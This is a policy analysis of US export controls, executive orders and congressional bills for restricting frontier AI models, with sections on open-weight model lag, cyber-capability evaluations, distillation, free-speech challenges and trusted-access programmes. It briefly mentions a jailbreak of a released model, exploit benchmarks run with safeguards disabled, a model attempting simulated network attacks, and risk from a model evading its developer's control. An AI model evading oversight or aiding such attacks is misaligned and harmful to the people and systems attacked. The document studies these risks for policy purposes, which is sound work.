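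President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second channel. It directed several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models". The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

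A draft in May allowed up to 90 days for the review, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up lasting structures and is the first time this administration has directly addressed testing before deployment.

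The framework followed in August. The order had already made participation voluntary for developers and the benchmarks behind the designation classified. It had also limited the framework to cyber capabilities, so helping with a pathogen would not make a model a covered model.

The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train on published questions and attackers could learn from them. But it could still publish a description of the threshold and what happens to a model that crosses it. Foreign customers need that information to judge how likely they are to lose access, and a company arguing its case before a judge needs it even more.

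The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. This limits only the framework, since another clause leaves every agency's existing powers intact. Ten days after the order, Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic. The order does not mention BIS, so it creates no formal path from an NSA designation to an export licence.

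BIS's published rules do not tie restrictions to evaluation results. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is based on the number of chips and who the customers are, and the Diffusion Rule was based on the number of training operations. An evaluation can still lead to an immediate licence requirement if BIS sends an is-informed letter, as Kessler says happened in June, but no published rule specifies which finding would lead to a letter.

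The release of GPT-5.6 shows how a restriction can come about without a letter. Citing press reports, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says that in late June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release, starting with a small group of approved organisations while officials examined security concerns. Anthropic's two models were still under export control at the time, so OpenAI had a strong incentive to agree. HSF Kramer doubts that the review process is truly voluntary when a developer that stays out risks a sudden export restriction. It also notes that Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and suggests that other companies may find this quicker than going to court. Negotiating may make sense for a single company, but it leaves the government's legal powers untested.

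### The bills in Congress

By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress had several proposals for testing or stopping dangerous models. The four in the table differ mainly in how much they let officials decide.

| Proposal | Who assesses the model | Finding required | What can follow | Challenge and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (September) | NSA | None reported | A review of 30 days, with one 30-day extension | None reported |
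| Senate draft (September) | Still in dispute | The model is unsafe | The government blocks its release | Federal court |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed private bodies for the largest developers | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce suspends or restricts the model | Hearing and court review; 45 days, then 90 |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | A federal judge suspends the model | A judge decides from the start |

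Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would come closest to a weapons test. The NSA would get full access to each of the most powerful models before release to test whether the model could launch a cyberattack or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports the time limits but no consequence for a model found to have these capabilities. If the bill sets none, it would delay a launch by up to 60 days, and officials would then have to rely on other powers, such as export control.

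The Senate draft would give the government the power it lacks to block unsafe releases, but it had no public text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating this power and a requirement that developers design against catastrophic risks. The senators had not agreed on who would run the tests.

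The FRONTIER Act has the most complete procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period, and the company would have known from the start what it had to fix.

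The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* finds the bill's warning system weak. Only the private bodies that assess the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce, and they would have 72 hours to do so. The bill does not require the Secretary to act on such a report. It also lets officials raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, and Canary wants them to be able to do both.

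The fourth proposal, which many reports call a bill, is a private draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. No member had introduced it when Politico described it on 16 October, and it was still an early draft on 5 November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company told Reuters the draft represents the proposals in the *Advanced AI Framework*. But the framework restricts government less than the draft does. It treats court action as one option among several, and also considers letting an agency impose penalties directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows California's 2025 law SB 53, which uses the same figures of $1 billion and 50 people.

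In the draft, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Commerce could ask a judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that hopes for more work could still be lenient, so the framework's idea of assigning evaluators at random is better. Anthropic lost two products to a letter in June and has an obvious interest in making Commerce go through a judge, but that does not make the proposal unreasonable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

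The standard of imminent catastrophe is poorly suited to an export restriction. In June, Commerce said it feared that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. A hostile intelligence service could use a model to read other governments' mail for years without killing anyone, and each theft might cost less than $1 billion. Under the last two proposals, officials might be unable to stop this until the same model also threatened an imminent catastrophe. Because the powers in those proposals cover a model's release or use in general, American hospitals and banks could lose access along with foreign spies.

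The FRONTIER Act's effect on export controls is unclear. Canary reads the Act's emergency section as the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. If that is right, Commerce could not send another letter like the one in June on those grounds. Commerce might still argue that diversion to foreign military intelligence is a different ground, and the bill would then leave the weakest part of the current system unchanged.

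Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Under an older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, developers could deploy models trained with more than 10^26 operations only after the Energy Department had tested them. Developers would also have to hand over weights, code and training data on request under that bill, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Evaluators need this access to elicit a model's capabilities well.

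None of these proposals is likely to pass in its present form. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and the bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, was by then rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

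### When export rules get in the evaluators' way

Any trigger based on evaluations needs people who can lawfully carry them out, and many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain how the deemed export rule affects them. A test that asks a model for help with a dangerous pathogen can produce controlled technology, in the model's answers or in the report on them. If an American tester in San Francisco shows that report to a British colleague in the same office, the law treats it as an export to Britain. The exemption for published information seldom helps, because companies keep their test results confidential.

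How much this matters depends on which regulations apply. Under the EAR, exporters need no licence to share certain biological technology with the 43 members of the Australia Group, countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons, which covers most Western testers. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations are stricter. They cover agents designed or modified for military use and require authorisation for almost any foreign person. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents.

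Authorisation from either department can take a month or more, but companies try to finish an evaluation in weeks. The wait could use up the entire 30-day review in the June executive order. A developer can wait, limit the work to Americans, or take a legal risk. If it excludes foreign experts, the evaluation may miss a dangerous ability that they would have found, and the weights may then go abroad.

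The EAR's limits on knowingly assisting biological weapons work could be read to cover American testers' evaluations. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith test should not count as assistance, but BIS had not confirmed this when they wrote. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were hindering safety tests, and asked for a general authorisation.

The same rules do give companies a reason to test. If a public model gives a foreign user controlled information about a pathogen, the export may be the developer's responsibility, so the developer has to know what the model will reveal. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep that incentive and add a narrow licence exception for approved evaluators and a matching exemption in the arms regulations. Approved organisations would screen their staff, keep records for inspection, and employ foreign experts only from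 low-risk countries. Both departments can also issue authorisations that last several years, which would suit a developer that uses the same outside experts for every model.

An order like the one in June can block evaluators even if they never see controlled biology. Anthropic submits its models to the UK AI Security Institute before release. Lutnick's first letter required a licence for every foreign person, so the institute's testers would have needed one to check whether the safeguards on Fable 5 had been repaired.

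## What foreign rivals and open-weight models already offer

The institute's testers do not need an American licence to examine a Chinese open-weight model, because anyone can download one. A hostile intelligence service can download it too, so a ban on a model like Fable 5 denies that service only the capabilities that the open-weight model lacks.

### Foreign availability in export law

Under the EAR, an exporter can ask BIS to find that a control is ineffective because of "foreign availability." The foreign item must be comparable in quality to the controlled American one, come from a source outside the United States, be available to the target country in practice, and be supplied in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. If BIS agrees, it normally lifts the control, but the President can keep it on national security grounds while diplomats press the supplier's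 government to impose its own.

Section 4817 of the 2018 Act, which Lutnick cited in June, also requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed an emerging technology, and how well an American control would limit its spread, before they identify it. A company would still struggle to win a lawsuit on this point. Cremean (2026), a law review article on the Act, argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions.

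Officials wrote the four conditions with goods such as machine tools in mind. An open-weight model easily meets the condition on supply because users can copy the file without limit, though they need chips to run it. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times, according to National Law Review. Whether a foreign model is of comparable quality is much harder to judge. It may equal an American model at translation and everyday programming but be far worse at breaking into a hardened server.

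### Added risk or the capability itself

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) compares two competing theories of when to control a model. Under the incremental-risk approach, officials restrict a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do by other means. Under the capability-based approach, they restrict any model that has the sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available.

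Suppose a group has a 2 per cent chance of completing an attack without AI, 12 per cent with the best open-weight model and 14 per cent with a new American one. An official who follows the capability-based approach compares the new model with no AI and counts an increase of 12 percentage points, while one who looks for added risk compares it with the open-weight model and counts an increase of 2.

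The argument for requiring added risk is that controlling something adversaries already have is expensive for American companies and their allied customers and denies the adversaries very little. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines which users have to look for it elsewhere. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in June when it reported that at least eight other models could reproduce the exploit from Fable 5.

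The best argument for the capability-based approach is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. Hoefer points out that officials who wait for proof that a model offers something new may act too late, and may lack the expertise to compare the model with everything available abroad. He expects agencies to gradually adopt a capability-based rule because it is easier to run, whether or not it is the better policy. Another argument is that when several countries can supply a dangerous item, each can excuse its own exports by pointing to the others. Members of the Australia Group limit this excuse by consulting one another before approving a sale that another member has refused, but AI models have no equivalent arrangement.

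Both approaches lead to restricting a model that is plainly ahead of all others, because such a model adds a great deal to what is already available. They lead to different decisions when a comparable foreign model exists, or when nobody knows whether one does. If a comparable model can already be downloaded publicly, the irreversible harm has happened and an American restriction cannot undo it. If nobody knows, there is good reason to hold the weights back until testers have made the comparison, because a transfer of weights is permanent.

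### The measured lag

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and American models as a lag. They find the older American model that scores about as well as a new open-weight one and count the months between the two releases. The CAISI estimates in the table come from its own published evaluations, and the others come from press reports. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI.

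| Who measured | Date (2026) | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Chinese models generally | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | November | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, possibly 9 |

The six-month lag for GLM-5.2 is based on CAISI's finding that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, so its November figure is close to that average.

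The sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI had estimated a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, which means it had narrowed by July. The gap is widening in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, while it is roughly constant in an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote itself, so no developer could have trained on the questions. DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it closer to GPT-5 in everything except mathematics. Private questions protect against memorised answers better than benchmarks a developer chooses, though The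 Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind American ones also depend on when the lag is measured. If an open-weight model matches a six-month-old American model on the day it comes out, and nobody releases a better open-weight model for three months, the lag grows to nine months. Two careful researchers could therefore differ by three months just because they measured on different days.

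Estimates of the lag may also differ because they define the frontier differently. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with publicly released American models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, about two months before it sold Fable 5, so the lag behind the best existing model was longer than the lag behind the best one on sale. Chinese companies may hold back stronger models too.

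### Kimi K3 and the hardest exploits

An average across subjects can be far off for hacking. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Within hours of release, the model topped a widely followed coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

CAISI and AISI then tested how well Kimi K3 could attack software. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But in 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest American models in the comparison did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. If the tasks are a fair sample, Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, still far below the American models' average of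 49 per cent.

These results weaken Anthropic's argument from June. Anthropic had found that Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could reproduce one demonstration. But even the stronger Kimi K3 could not write the full exploits that the best American models could. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison applies most to someone who obtains the weights.

Kimi K3 is still dangerous. It completed AISI's simulated network attack in one run out of ten, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help if it had initial access to the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation, also found it substantially more reliable over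 long attacks than earlier open-weight models. The government testers ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and their overall estimate of its ability has a wide margin of error.

An attacker who wants to break into a small company can already download a capable tool, but one who needs a new Chrome exploit would gain a great deal from an American model without safeguards. BIS could reasonably find foreign availability for models capable of the simpler attack but not for those capable of the harder one.

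### Why biology may follow a different timetable

The general lag is weak evidence of the lag in biological weapons capability. Bloomfield and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts' knowledge of biology. If a lag of four to nine months applied, open-weight models would have reached the same level between October 2025 and May 2026. They may have done so on written questions, which developers can train models for. But Chinese companies compete mainly on programming and mathematics, and have less commercial reason to pay biologists for training data. Companies can also remove dangerous material from the data before training.

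Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as good at biology as possible. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released almost four months earlier, and was far behind human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. On most of the tests, other open-weight models already did about as well as the copy. These results are more than a year old, and a lag on the hardest laboratory problems could have grown or shrunk since then without affecting the general indexes.

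Openly available biological design tools may not lag behind closed ones at all, because universities and non-profits publish many of the strongest, including the Arc Institute's Evo 2. Barring the export of a closed American chatbot might keep advice from novices for some time, but a skilled team looking for a design could probably use a published tool.

### How capability spreads without an export of weights

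Developers need only hosted access to a model to distill it. In a November joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" relies on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data for training Chinese ones. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check all of its evidence.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. These figures are good evidence that the companies extracted data on a large scale, but they do not show how much the data improved the companies' own models.

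The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at exploits than at ordinary programming. If an American provider's filters block requests for exploits, a rival training a model on those answers gets plenty of good code but few working attacks. Filters on hosted access therefore keep exploits from users and out of rivals' training data. Ahmed lists export controls and tighter defences against distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

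Theft is harder to document. Hoefer cites a single-source report that the June order partly responded to fears that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might distil it, but Anthropic says the issue was never raised. The best-established cases involve other kinds of loss. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. He took plans and technical documents, not a model. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked onto a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

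Published research spreads capability too. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, along with its training method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. But even a company that learns only that an approach works can avoid many failed experiments.

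A licence requirement for weights reduces the number of places from which someone could steal them, but it does nothing about fraudulent accounts or published papers.

### Why published weights escape control

Under the EAR, software and technology count as published when they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting a file on an open website is enough. The 2025 control on weights kept the exclusion for published items, though Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that it depends on the developer's release terms.

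*The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that BIS did not restrict published weights because it judged in 2025 that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason, that nobody can contain weights once they are public.

The practical reason applies only to weights that are already public. A developer can't recall a model once its weights are published, which is a reason to test it before its first release. Yet the administration's voluntary review reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticises this omission.

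BIS could narrow the exclusion by rule, as it did for firearms in 2020. It still controls certain files that a machine can use to make a gun's frame or receiver, even if someone posts them online. A similar exception for the weights of models above a weapons-capability threshold would cover American developers, but they would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech.

### What the encryption cases settled

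Courts last considered such a challenge in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Lawfare recounts the case of Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both. A district court held that the paper and the source code were speech under the First Amendment, and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a rule requiring official approval before speaking).

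An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a final answer. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. These cases support treating source code as speech, but they do not rule out every export licence requirement for it.

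A free-speech case is harder for a developer to win over weights than over source code, because nobody can read weights the way programmers read code. Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. A Lawfare article argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech", so any restriction would have to pass the most demanding constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's answers are poorly described as communication between people, but accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional. After the June order, The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) described the export controls as a prior restraint on a company that operates "expressive systems".

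In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case: a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and a burden of proof on the government. An is-informed letter with no end date guarantees none of these. Vagle's approach is prudent because a licensing system with these protections would be more likely to survive if a court later ruled that weights were speech.

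### Chokepoints before and after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. On that reasoning, the US government can restrict the chips a developer needs for training, hosted access that a rival could use for distillation, and publication by American companies, but it has no direct way to stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing their weights.

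The US government can punish Chinese companies after they release open models. In July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions might deter American businesses from using Chinese models, but a foreign military could still download them.

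Beijing may itself reduce the supply of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes draft rules of 16 October that would add 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to China's export control list, prohibiting exports of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. Companies already have to register exports of any of the 40 while regulators consider comments, but it is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model.

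If the final rules restrict the publication of weights, foreign availability would fall for a criminal group or for Iran, but not for the Chinese military, which could still use models made in China. Officials therefore have to assess foreign availability separately for each adversary, and for China they should include models that Chinese companies have never published.

### A lead of four, eight or 24 months

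Suppose an American model can write exploits that no open-weight model can match, and officials bar an adversary from getting it on the day it is finished. The adversary gets the same ability when someone publishes an equal model, T months later. It may also get in earlier through theft or false accounts. If the chance of that is 5 per cent a month, the average delay in months is:

(1 − 0.95^T) ÷ 0.05

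Suppose also that defenders have the model from the start and use it to halve the number of unpatched flaws every four months. All these figures are invented.

| Equal open-weight model arrives after | Average delay | Flaws still unpatched when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.7 months | 50% |
| 8 months | 6.7 months | 25% |
| 24 months | 14.2 months | 1.6% |

Most published estimates of the general lag fall between the four-month and eight-month cases. The 24-month case is longer than any of them, though no one has yet measured the lag for the full browser exploits on which Kimi K3 scored zero.

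With a 24-month lead, the adversary has a 71 per cent chance of gaining access before the open-weight model arrives, so better security helps a lot. Halving the monthly chance of theft or fraud to 2.5 per cent would add about four months to the average delay, but only a few days if the lead were four months. Acting quickly matters more when the lead is short, because officials who take two months to impose the bar will have used up half of a four-month lead.

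The delay helps against cyberattacks only if defenders have the model in the meantime. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi argues that defenders need a better model than the attackers, and need it first, because attackers who start at the same time can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. The June order shut out defenders along with everyone else. Under an order like that, the adversary would still have to wait for an open-weight model, but the flaws would remain unpatched when it arrived.

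*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, none of them had a clear answer. If the lead were four months, the bar in this example would serve no purpose after four months. An official who barred models only when they added risk would then lift it, while one who followed the capability-based approach would keep it, even though the adversary no longer needed the American model.

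## When a bar on training abroad or export is justified

A four-month lead may or may not be worth protecting. It depends on what an adversary would do with the model in those months, and on what the bar would cost everyone else. The case for keeping a model from a particular recipient, or for forbidding a developer to train it in a particular country, rests on five premises:

1. The model would give serious uplift towards a weapon to the recipient, or to someone who could take it from the recipient.
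2. They could not soon get comparable help elsewhere.
3. The restriction would hold at the point where officials apply it.
4. The harm it averted would exceed its cost in trade, allied trust and lost defence.
5. No milder measure would do.

A bar is justified only if all five conditions hold. Officials will seldom be sure of the first three, but they can account for that uncertainty by lowering their estimate of how much harm the bar would prevent, which makes the fourth harder to meet.

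### Objections and replies

Export law restricts access by country, but much of the worry about uplift concerns novices, who live everywhere. An American student who wants to make a pathogen can still use a model that the government has barred only to foreigners. Foreign state programmes, the usual targets of export controls, employ experts who gain less from the same advice. Officials therefore cannot justify a bar on foreign customers by pointing to novices. They have a stronger case when the recipient is a hostile intelligence service and the weapon is a cyberattack. Such a service has skilled people but never enough, and a model that finds and exploits flaws lets each one attack more targets. Officials therefore have to argue the first premise for a specific kind of recipient.

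Officials could use a bar to keep a lead of some months indefinitely if they kept testing models, always covered the newest capability, and lifted the bar on each older one once open-weight models matched it. Opponents of a bar expect rivals to catch up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. If so, a bar on Mythos Preview would be pointless by the middle of 2027, but newer models could still be ahead. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model, available by November, scored 76.3 per cent on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

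The history of encryption counts against the third premise. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts that President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in November 1996, after Daniel Bernstein's first win in court. However, one student could write Bernstein's program, and anyone could retype it. The weights of a closed frontier model are very expensive to produce and exist in few copies, which their owner can guard. The precedent is more worrying for hosted access, where the government's authority is in doubt and a hostile user can open an account under a false name.

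The fourth premise makes it easy for officials to underestimate the harm a bar causes. Lost sales appear in a company's accounts, but nobody records the flaw that a German engineer failed to find or the contract that a ministry decided not to sign. Nobody can put a reliable figure on an attack that has never happened, either. The best response is to write down rough estimates of all of these anyway, because officials who refuse are still guessing, and nobody else can check their guesses.

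A short bar can be reasonable while a developer builds a milder measure, as long as the bar ends when that measure works. Opponents can nearly always name a milder measure, such as selling hosted access while keeping the weights at home, which avoids the one loss that nobody can reverse. Hosted access is a good alternative for most customers, but it is only as safe as its safeguards. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5, and someone jailbroke it within days.

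### Measures short of a bar

| Measure | Risk it meets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of powerful models, large customers and security incidents | Officials learn of a danger too late | Everything else, since a report stops nobody |
| Identity checks | Anonymous and fraudulent accounts, including those used for distillation | Front companies and stolen passwords |
| Stronger safeguards | Misuse by ordinary customers | New jailbreaks, and any use by someone who holds the weights |
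| Trusted access | Attackers getting a capability that defenders need | Dishonest staff at a vetted organisation, and defenders who are not on the list |
| Hosted access without transfer of weights | Permanent loss of the model and removal of its safeguards | Distillation, and misuse through an account |
| Training only at secured sites | Theft or seizure before anyone has tested the model | Misuse after release |
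| Full bar | Every lawful route by which the recipient could get the model | Theft and foreign equivalents |

Because these measures address different risks, a stricter one does not always make a milder one unnecessary. Even if a government confined all training to guarded sites in Texas, an intelligence service could still use the finished model through a front company. Developers already combine several measures. Anthropic, for example, restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and keeps their prompts and answers for 30 days by default for monitoring.

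### How Project Glasswing selects defenders

Trusted access, best known from Glasswing, is the most developed alternative to a bar on a cyber-capable model. Anthropic started Glasswing in April 2026 with 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organisations it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, and by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The count is Anthropic's own, but it gives some idea of how much defence a government gives up when it denies such partners access to the model.

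In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to the Free Press Journal. The organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and many were vendors or non-profits whose code others rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

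A regional hospital or a town's waterworks will never meet that standard. It benefits when a partner repairs software it uses, but gets no help with its own systems. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, so the 200 or so partners in June were at most one in a thousand of those who will need them.

The company has since widened access in other ways. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches, could now use Mythos 5. A product like this gives an attacker less than open-ended access to the model would, though an attacker could still use it to scan other people's published code. The company also set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. In October, Anthropic's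 *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level of access with three tiers. According to Anthropic's help pages, independent researchers and people who hunt for bugs for rewards can apply for one, Defense Access. The other two, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, are for organisations.

Wider access to a model that finds software flaws helps only if someone then fixes them. Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. That is a good reason to give access first to the organisations that maintain widely used software, whatever country they are in.

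### Allied governments with and without access

Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing in April, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe. Only Germany's said it was discussing Mythos with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

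The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer for access than the British. Anthropic proposed giving it access in late May, and the agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The two sides had argued for months over the type and scope of access, and the June order complicated their talks. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. If open-weight models trail by four to nine months, a wait of more than three months uses up at least a third of a nine-month lead and most of a four-month lead.

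eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September Anthropic excluded Britain's institute too from its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, and gave access only to selected American organisations. A year earlier, government researchers had worked with unreleased systems at several stages of development, and Anthropic had changed its defences in response to their findings. Testers who first see a model after its launch can still find faults, but the developer can no longer fix them before customers use the model.

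Washington had asked companies including Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold models from the institute, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. It reversed course in October after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for access. The institute was never fully excluded. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September, according to the British government in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By October the institute was also testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

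Commerce had withdrawn its export controls on 30 June, so Britain apparently lost access through a request and regained it through lobbying, with no published rule governing either change. The United States also loses when Britain is cut off, because the British institute, which is larger and better funded than CAISI, looks for faults in American safeguards.

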